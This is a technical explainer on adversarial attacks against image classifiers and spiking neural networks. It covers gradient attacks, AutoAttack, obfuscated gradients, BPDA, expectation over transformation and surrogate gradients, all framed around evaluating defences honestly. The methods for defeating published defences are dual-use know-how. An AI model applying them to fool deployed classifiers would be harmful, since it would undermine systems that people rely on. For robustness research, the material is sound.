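# Adversarial attacks beyond standard gradient methods, and what they show about defences

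## What does a standard gradient attack do, and when does it miss?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Usually the input is a photograph, and the change makes an image classifier name a different object, while a person would still name the same one. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences against it ever since. They mostly test a defence by attacking the defended model, which means searching for adversarial examples, and they report the share of inputs for which the search finds none.

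That share depends on both the defence and the search. Most searches follow the gradient of the model's loss, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Where the gradient is missing or misleading, the search fails and the defence looks strong, whether or not adversarial examples exist. Researchers have therefore built other search methods, mostly for image classifiers and mostly on three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

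### Logits, budgets and access

A classifier takes an image x and computes a raw score, or logit, z(i) for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j), where the sum runs over all classes j, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Suppose it correctly predicts class y for x. A second image x′ is then an adversarial example if its pixel values are valid, its largest logit belongs to a class other than y, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class for x′, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular class t.

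Four norms measure the distance. The L0 norm counts the coordinates that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest single change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, adopted budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit.

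A robustness figure means little without the norm used to measure the size of the attack's changes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model which withstands dense changes (L2, L∞) may do substantially worse against sparse ones (L0, L1), and that the available benchmarks don't test sparse changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception, but they use three of them because earlier work did.

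The other half of a threat model is the attacker's access to the target. A white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and weights, including any defence, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the target's outputs, or has no access to it at all. Most defences are claimed to hold in the white-box setting, and the RobustBench leaderboard assumes that setting.

### One step, many steps, smallest step

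The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arrived at it through a linear model, which scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the score rises most when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of coordinates, even though the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε. With 3,072 coordinates, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.96.

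The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries this over to a deep network by treating its loss L as linear near x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels. For logistic regression, the step is exactly the worst perturbation the L∞ budget allows. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such model, which classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the step only approximates the worst perturbation, but in 2014 it was enough to make an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST images at the same budget.

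Deep networks do curve, and a long step along the initial gradient can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · g)

The step size is α, and Proj pulls the result back inside the budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form for the direction g, which is the unit-size vector that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. For L∞ that is the sign of the gradient, and Proj clips each value to within ε of the original. For L2 it is the gradient divided by its length. The search starts from a random point inside the budget, and the loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p(y), which grows as the model's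 confidence in the right class falls. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also uses the attack for adversarial training, which makes an adversarial version of each training image and then updates the weights on that version.

Carlini and Wagner asked for something else, the smallest perturbation δ that works at all. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z(i) − z(t), −κ )

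When κ is zero, f reaches zero as soon as the target class t has the highest logit. With a larger κ, the search continues until t leads by κ. A binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack still succeeds. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the loss function f on MNIST and found that the quality of the results varied threefold. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave the worst results. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a weight c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

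In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed PGD's weak results partly on its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and decides at preset checkpoints whether to halve it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and later ones are closer together. Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

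### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that, for the norms above, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack instead tries a finite number of perturbations. When it succeeds on an image, the altered image is proof that the model is not robust on that input. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. If an attack breaks 4,000 of 10,000 test images, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, but the attack gives no lower bound.

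A lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack has to come from certification, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and their attacks brought the measured accuracy down to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Few models have bounds this close. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench includes a certified model with a lower bound of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with over 93% for the leading entries. For nearly all other models, only the upper bound measured by attacks is informative, and a high value may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues complain that the usual evaluation offers no way to tell which.

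### How the search goes wrong

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, and they distinguished three kinds.

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is wrong, typically because the defence includes an operation with jumps. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, and a toy classifier reads one pixel and changes its answer once the rounded value exceeds 0.45. Pixel values of 0.419, 0.42 and 0.421 all round to 0.4, so the loss is flat around 0.42 and the gradient there is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays at 0.42 however many steps it takes. But adding 0.05 gives 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the classifier's answer.

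In the toy case, a random start might make the attack work. With ε = 0.05, the start falls anywhere between 0.37 and 0.47, and one start in five lands above 0.45. A random start helps little with a real image, where many pixels usually need to move in a coordinated way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so on average it does not change the score.

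Jumps can also occur deep inside a network. Tramèr and colleagues describe k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which outputs are kept, so the predictions jump erratically and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network each time they run. A gradient computed for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next, so the attack's steps partly cancel out. Averaging gradients over several draws helps, and Croce and Hein average 20 at each point. The same image can also receive different answers on different runs, which makes it harder to define what is being measured.

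Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds the input through a long loop of computation before classifying it. The gradient of such a loop is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of two to about 10¹⁵, and neither gives the attack a usable step.

A loss can also go flat, or saturate, without any such machinery. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, in which the correct class y has weight −(1 − p(y)) and every other class i has weight p(i). Suppose the three largest logits are 10, 8 and 5, the correct class has the largest, and the remaining classes are negligible. Then p(y) is about 0.88, and the correct class has a weight of about −0.12, large enough for a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it makes the other classes'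 probabilities so small that ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the computed gradient becomes zero too.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough for plain PGD to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports the same dependence on logit scale in a model whose logits were multiplied by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. A defence can therefore raise its measured robustness by becoming overconfident.

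Carlini and Wagner's margin, the difference between two logits, removes most of the trouble. It still depends on scale, though, and *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits as the reason for the next repair. This is Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

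DLR = −( z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i) ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 10, 8 and 5 it equals −2/5, and for 1000, 800 and 500 it is −2/5 again.

On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the choice of loss mattered much more than the step-size rule. The best-performing fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR, while Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%. The plain margin loss did about as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

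An attacker can detect a flat loss from its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe a more fundamental problem, a loss whose highest value does not correspond to a misclassification. An attack on such a loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

An untargeted attack can also miss because its margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The attack may be unable to reach that class even when it could reach a lower-ranked one. Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss with runs aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five restarts, but four extra runs seem unlikely to explain a twelve-point gap. On MNIST, the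 targeted attack was more often slightly weaker.

Lastly, an attack may stop too early. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on what convergence required. A high iteration count doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because the loss under fixed-step PGD tends to level off after a few iterations. Restarting from new points can help more. On a model with the k-winners-take-all defence, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, a standard battery of attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, and restarting one of those attacks 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. Many restarts can also make up for a weaker attack method. Against another defence, a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each reduced accuracy to 52.81%, slightly below the 52.84% that Croce and Hein reached with far less computation.

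### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed set, AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations against each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which uses local linear approximations to look for the smallest perturbation that works, also against nine target classes.
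- Square Attack, a black-box random search that spends 5,000 queries (evaluations of the target).

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 deterministic models from published papers. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. No single attack would have matched these results. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy got below the published figure for only 21 of the 49 models, and on one model it left a robust accuracy of 89.48% where the DLR version left 0%. The DLR version was the most consistent, always less than 12 points behind the best attack. At worst, FAB was 59 points behind and Square Attack was 70 points behind, but Square Attack was the strongest of the four on MNIST.

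RobustBench ranks submitted models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the fixed budget, with each attack run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Its maintainers exclude models that have zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimisation loop before answering. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient, so the leaderboard is reliable partly because it leaves out the defences that are hardest to test. The software also warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved, since an attack without gradients should not beat attacks that use them.

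AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a September paper on a new kind of defence, reports results on it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 budget is unrealistically strong, because at that budget simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. This is a fair point about deployed systems that screen inputs with a detector, but AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, whereas an attacker who knew about one would try to.

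Alongside AutoAttack's figure, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. Its maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one particular defence, as complementary. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry stood at 73.71% on both measures. The entry below it was the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. AutoAttack measured that version's robust accuracy at 75.28%, but Auto-PGD with a substitute for the component's gradient reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the component. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, another MeanSparse entry dropped from 44.78% to 42.25% in the same way.

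The attack on MeanSparse follows a gradient other than the target's own, as do many methods beyond standard gradient attacks. BPDA replaces one troublesome component on the backward pass only. Other methods compute the whole perturbation on a different model, either a substitute trained to imitate the target or an existing network. Some average gradients over altered copies of the image. FAB does use the target's own gradients, to estimate where the boundary between two classes lies, and Square Attack uses no gradients. Using a gradient from elsewhere can help an attack more than refining the target's own. For example, a network with a differential-equation block, also on the CIFAR-10 list, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% once evaluators added perturbations that Auto-PGD had computed on the ordinary network underneath it.

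## What can stand in for a gradient that is missing or misleading?

When a defence spoils the gradient, an attacker who knows how the defence works can often replace the gradient with another source of direction and otherwise run the same search. Athalye and colleagues had a technique for each kind of obfuscated gradient, and used these to defeat, at least in part, seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference.

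### A smooth function on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass runs from the image to the loss and stores the output of every layer. The backward pass runs from the loss to the pixels and multiplies the layers' derivatives together on the way. A rounding layer has a derivative of zero, so the whole product is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this in four steps:

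1. Run the image through the true model, rounding included, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the output of the rounding layer in the usual way.
3. Multiply by the derivative of a similar smooth function instead of the layer's own, and continue back to the pixels.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step, and run the new image through the true model to see whether the answer has changed.

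Many defences only clean up the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, so the cleaned image is close to the original. The natural replacement for the cleaning step's derivative is then the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. In the earlier toy case, the defence rounds a pixel of 0.42 to 0.4, and the classifier changes its answer once the rounded value exceeds 0.45. Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 in the rounded value. The true gradient at the original pixel is 1 × 0 = 0, but BPDA gives 1 × 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.01, PGD raises the pixel to 0.46 in four steps, the defence rounds it to 0.5, and the classifier changes its answer. Athalye and colleagues used the identity in this way against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel of a photograph.

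The smooth function must replace the layer only in the backward pass. If it also replaces the layer in the forward pass, the attacker computes the gradient of a different model. Athalye and colleagues tried using it in both passes and found the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

Thermometer encoding, the less badly affected of the two, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds only the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with a ramp that stays at zero up to its threshold and then rises with slope 1. For a pixel of 0.66, the first six ramps have values from 0.56 down to 0.06. These are poor approximations of the six ones they replace, but that does no harm because BPDA uses only the slopes. An attack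 that the defence's designers built for the encoding left 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), whereas BPDA left 0%.

The designers had also used their attack to train a model adversarially, and reported 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the weak attack used in training.

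A poor replacement can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the toy defence rounds the pixel and then inverts it, so that 0.42 reaches the classifier as 0.6, and the classifier changes its answer when it receives less than 0.55. The loss now rises as the received value falls, with slope −1. If the attacker still uses the identity as the replacement, PGD lowers the pixel to 0.37, the edge of the budget, and the classifier still receives 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.46 would have changed the answer, and a replacement with slope −1 would have made PGD raise it.

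One method detects adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality, a quantity computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Its designers attacked it by adding the detector's score to the loss, and never succeeded. The gradient was based on distances to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image is altered, so the gradient was a poor guide. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy fell to 2% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and the detector labelled 97% of the altered images benign, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

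### Averaging over random draws

Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it. The attacker knows the distribution T of the transformations but not which one the defence will draw next, so the sensible target is the expected loss. Expectation over transformation (EOT) rests on the fact that an expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

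∇ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Here f is the classifier, t is a transformation drawn from T, and the last sum runs over k independent draws t₁ to tₖ. The first equality holds only if the probabilities in T do not depend on x. If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can apply BPDA to each sampled transformation. Athalye and colleagues did this against a defence that rebuilds the image from randomly chosen patches.

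If one pixel's gradient has a standard deviation of σ between draws, the average over k draws has a standard error of σ/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient. If the true value is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and the errors follow a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, averaging ten draws gives it 74% of the time, and averaging a hundred gives it 98% of the time.

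Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass, so a 100-step attack with ten draws per step needs 1,000 of each. The attacker usually needs far fewer than a hundred draws per step, because errors at successive steps are independent and partly cancel over the run. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in every layer. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. An attack with averaged gradients reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

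The standard error in the formula depends on σ and k, not on how many random patterns a defence can produce, so an attack doesn't have to cover them all. Another defence resizes an ImageNet photograph and pads it with zeros, both at random, with about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the undefended classifier got right, and they called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns throughout their attack, and accuracy fell to 0%. Because the defended classifier's answers vary between runs, they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

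### Taking an inner loop out of the calculation

Some defences run an optimisation on the image before classifying it. A simple example is a loop that moves a pair of pixel values, in many small steps, to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. Differentiating through every step may make the gradient vanish or explode. But the loop leaves points already on the circle unchanged, so the attacker can search only those points. Writing the pair as (cos z, sin z) lets the attacker follow the gradient with respect to the angle z without differentiating through the loop.

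In reparameterisation, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence's loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attack then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)).

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which relies on a generator G, a network trained to turn random vectors z into images of handwritten digits. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x and then classifies G(z). Its designers had attacked it by differentiating through the search, and fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time even with no limit on the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues minimised this instead:

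‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The attack always found an adversarial example among the generator's own images, at a mean L2 distance nearly one and a half times what the undefended classifier required.

These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they did not defeat the real one because its search is imprecise. Given one of the generator's images, the search often returns a different one, so the condition g(h(z)) = h(z) fails. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy to 55%. It is hard to credit the defence with that 55%, since its basic idea offers no protection and only its search errors hindered the attacker. Newer defences that clean images with diffusion models have longer loops, and evaluators approximate gradients there too.

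### Networks whose units fire or stay silent

In a spiking neural network, the missing derivative is part of the model and not of an added defence. These networks pass information in pulses, as biological neurons do, and they can run on specialised chips with little energy. Each unit keeps a running total called the membrane potential. In a common version, the potential at time t is

u(t) = λ · u(t − 1) + input(t)

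with λ between 0 and 1, so that old input leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the unit outputs 1 and resets to zero. Otherwise it outputs 0. A tiny change to u almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

Training needs a derivative, as an attack does, so engineers use a surrogate gradient on the backward pass, a bump-shaped function centred on the threshold. This amounts to applying BPDA at every unit and every time step. The finished network runs without the surrogate, so an attacker may not know which one its makers used, but can choose a different one.

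The shape of the bump matters a great deal. One common choice is the arctangent surrogate,

g(v) = α / (2 · [1 + (παv/2)²])

where v is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α is the sharpness. With α = 20, the value is 10 at the threshold but only 0.01 at a distance of 1. Ten layers of units at that distance would multiply the gradient by about 10⁻²⁰. With α = 0.2, the values are 0.1 and 0.091, so nothing vanishes, but the gradient hardly distinguishes a unit that is about to fire from one that is far from firing. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, call these two failures gradient vanishing and gradient mismatch.

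They also measured how much the choice of surrogate matters by attacking one CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 and changing only the attacker's surrogate. A narrow rectangle fooled the network on 27.20% of the images it had classified correctly. The rectangle used in training, twice as wide, fooled it on 52.36%, and an arctangent on 68.56%. Their own surrogate, a bell curve whose width follows the spread of the membrane potentials, did best at 79.56%. So the surrogate used to train a network is not necessarily a good one for attacking it, though many evaluations had reused it.

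In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues shuffled the order of each unit's pulses in six trained networks. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points, so the timing of the pulses carried little information. Their attack therefore ignores individual pulses and differentiates through each unit's firing rate, which rises fairly smoothly with its input. On one CIFAR-10 network, this raised FGSM's success rate on correctly classified images from 86.28% to 93.74%.

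### A surrogate that adapts during the attack

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a measure of how far the gradient has vanished. For a unit at distance v from its threshold, G(v) is the share of the total area under the bump-shaped surrogate gradient that lies between −|v| and |v|. G is close to 1 when the bump is narrow and the unit is far from its threshold. The ideal surrogate would be as sharp as possible, to stay close to the true step, while keeping G below a limit A.

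G rises ever more slowly as the distance grows, so it is a concave function. By Jensen's inequality, its average over many distances is then no greater than its value at the average distance. To keep the average of G at or below A, it is enough to choose α so that G equals A at the average distance. Wang and colleagues estimate this distance as the attack proceeds, separately for each image, unit and time step:

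α = ω / (M + 1.5 · D)

M is a running average of |v|, D is a running average of how much |v| differs from M, and ω depends on A and the type of bump. For the arctangent and A = 0.87, ω is about 3.1. If we ignore D, a unit that stays about 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of about 31, and one that stays about 1 away gets about 3.1.

The attack also has its own step rule, stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD). Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the full step, even where the gradient's sign flips at each iteration because the gradient is unreliable. SA-PGD changes each pixel by

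clip( η · m / √v̄, −η, η )

where η is the maximum step, m is a decaying sum of past gradients and v̄ is a decaying sum of their squares. In a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign, the terms of m cancel while those of v̄ add up, so the pixel moves little. The clipping stops any pixel from moving further than η. A version without it did better than Auto-PGD at first but fell behind in longer runs.

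Wang and colleagues tested networks trained in four ways. Two add a penalty to adversarial training, either on the weights (RAT) or on dense gradients (SR), and another, TRADES, is a well-known variant of adversarial training. The strongest earlier method on these networks was HART, which combines firing rates with timing. Wang and colleagues report success rates but don't say which images they count. Their figures for one dataset are all exact tenths of a per cent, which suggests that they count the whole test set, so robust accuracy is probably 100% minus the success rate. The table gives the converted figures for CIFAR-10, with 100 iterations at 8/255.

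| Training | No attack | Auto-PGD, training surrogate | Auto-PGD, HART | Auto-PGD, adaptive surrogate | SA-PGD, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.69% | 24.62% | 22.78% | 15.94% | 11.56% |
| RAT | 80.03% | 29.19% | 26.85% | 18.51% | 13.56% |
| Adversarial training with SR | 77.93% | 39.18% | 34.23% | 26.24% | 23.00% |
| TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 29.37% | 24.09% | 20.44% |

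The new attack lowers robust accuracy by between 13 and 17 points more than Auto-PGD with the training surrogate. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy falls from 11.78% to 6.81%, and on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, it falls from 63.9% to 50.9%. But HART did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate on networks that turn pixel values into random pulses.

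About two thirds of the improvement on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network came without adaptation, from replacing the training surrogate with an arctangent and tuning one sharpness for all units. Under SA-PGD, accuracy was 24.89% with the training surrogate, 15.96% with the fixed arctangent and 11.56% with the adaptive version. Wang and colleagues also tuned A for each network and reported the best result, while two of the earlier methods used the settings from their original papers. Such tuning is fair for estimating robustness, since a real attacker can tune too, but it favours the new method in a comparison of attacks.

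The experiments also reversed some earlier rankings. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left 36.06% accuracy with the firing-rate method of Bu and colleagues, and 30.69% with the surrogate of Lun and colleagues. Both methods did worse than the plain training surrogate, though each had mostly beaten it in its own paper. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests were too short and favoured methods that make fast early progress. Bu and colleagues did run PGD for only five steps, but they also tested networks without adversarial training, so attack length may not fully explain the reversal.

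Even 11.56% is only an upper bound, because attack success rates were still rising after 1,000 iterations, and replacing the arctangent surrogate with a triangular one lowered the same network's accuracy to 10.47%. Wang and colleagues also conclude that spiking networks usually learn from weak attacks during adversarial training, because the examples are made with only five to ten PGD steps and the training surrogate. The network with thermometer encoding was also trained on weak attacks.

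### Robust networks or sparse gradients?

Luu and Luu (2026) interpret the failure of gradient attacks on spiking networks differently. In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, they found that some undefended spiking networks kept up to 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 22.71% for a network trained with RAT. Without an attack, the RAT-trained network was more accurate, at 92.69% compared with 73.34%. They attribute the undefended networks' robustness to sparse gradients, arguing that if most entries of the gradient are zero, an attacker gains nothing by changing most pixels.

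To test their explanation, Luu and Luu replaced max pooling, which passes the gradient to only one input in each small region, with average pooling, which spreads it over all of them. The gradients became denser, and one network's accuracy under PGD fell from 34.33% to 25.72%. This fits their explanation, but PGD may also have been too weak against the original network, because denser gradients would make its search more effective. Luu and Luu checked that the gradients had a stable size, which rules out gradients that vanish or explode but not ones that point the wrong way. They concede that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results and call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients.

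The argument itself also has a problem, because the true derivative of a spiking network with respect to its input is zero almost everywhere, which is as sparse as a gradient can be, yet such networks are easy to fool. In tests by Bu and colleagues, five PGD steps at the same budget fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks on more than 99% of the images they had classified correctly, except when the network turned pixels into random pulses. Luu and Luu measured the sparsity of a surrogate gradient, and a different surrogate could give a denser gradient for the same network.

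The SR row in the table offers better evidence, because SR penalises dense gradients during training and Wang and colleagues attacked the result with several surrogates. On CIFAR-10, SR added 14.6 points to the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training under the earlier attack, which used the training surrogate, and 11.4 points under the new one. On CIFAR-100, the advantage stayed at about 5.5 points. Sparse gradients, or whatever else the penalty changes, seem to make these networks harder to fool. But the network's robust accuracy fell from 39.18% to 23.00% under the new attack, so a good part of the original figure was due to the earlier attack being weak. Wang and colleagues didn't test undefended networks like those of Luu and Luu, and the 40.55% reported for those networks hasn't yet been tested against this kind of attack.

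### What an attack with a stand-in can prove

The attacker checks the final image on the real model, so a successful attack is valid however crude the stand-in for the gradient was. A failed attack may only mean that the stand-in was poor.

Wang and colleagues found a clear case of this when they attacked a CIFAR-10 network built from parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn their own thresholds. Using Auto-PGD with the same budget each time, they measured robust accuracy of 55.29% with HART, 21.51% with the training surrogate and 2.75% with the adaptive surrogate. HART's derivation assumes a different type of neuron. An evaluator who relied on HART alone would have concluded that the network was robust on more than half of the test images.

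To guard against an unlucky choice of surrogate gradient, *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) runs each attack with a range of surrogates in turn until one succeeds. Trying more surrogates can only lower the measured robust accuracy, but an attack that fails with all of them may still succeed with one that wasn't tried.

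## How does a local linear approximation point to smaller perturbations?

Under an L∞ budget, PGD uses the sign of the gradient and discards its size, which measures how fast the logits change as the image changes. Combined with the logits, the size gives an estimate of the distance to each wrong class, and so of which class an attack can reach with the smallest perturbation.

### The distance to a wrong class

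Consider a linear classifier whose logit for class i is z(i) = w(i)·x + b(i), where w(i) is a vector of weights and b(i) is a constant, the bias. It correctly predicts class y for the image x, so for any wrong class i the gap

g(i) = z(y) − z(i)

is positive. A perturbation δ reduces the gap by (w(i) − w(y))·δ, and the two classes tie when this reduction equals g(i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reduction is at most ‖w(i) − w(y)‖ · ‖δ‖, and δ achieves the maximum only if it points along w(i) − w(y). The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between y and i is therefore

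δ = g(i) · (w(i) − w(y)) / ‖w(i) − w(y)‖²

and its length is the distance to that boundary:

d(i) = g(i) / ‖w(i) − w(y)‖

The gap includes the biases. The weight vector w(i) is the gradient of z(i), so the denominator is the norm of the difference between two gradients. An attacker can compute this norm for any differentiable network.

Suppose the true class scores 5, class B scores 4 and class C scores 3, and the gradient differences have norms of 0.5 for B and 4 for C. The distance to B is 1/0.5 = 2, and the distance to C is 2/4 = 0.5. With a budget of 1, an attack aimed at B must fail but one aimed at C can succeed, even though C has a lower score than B.

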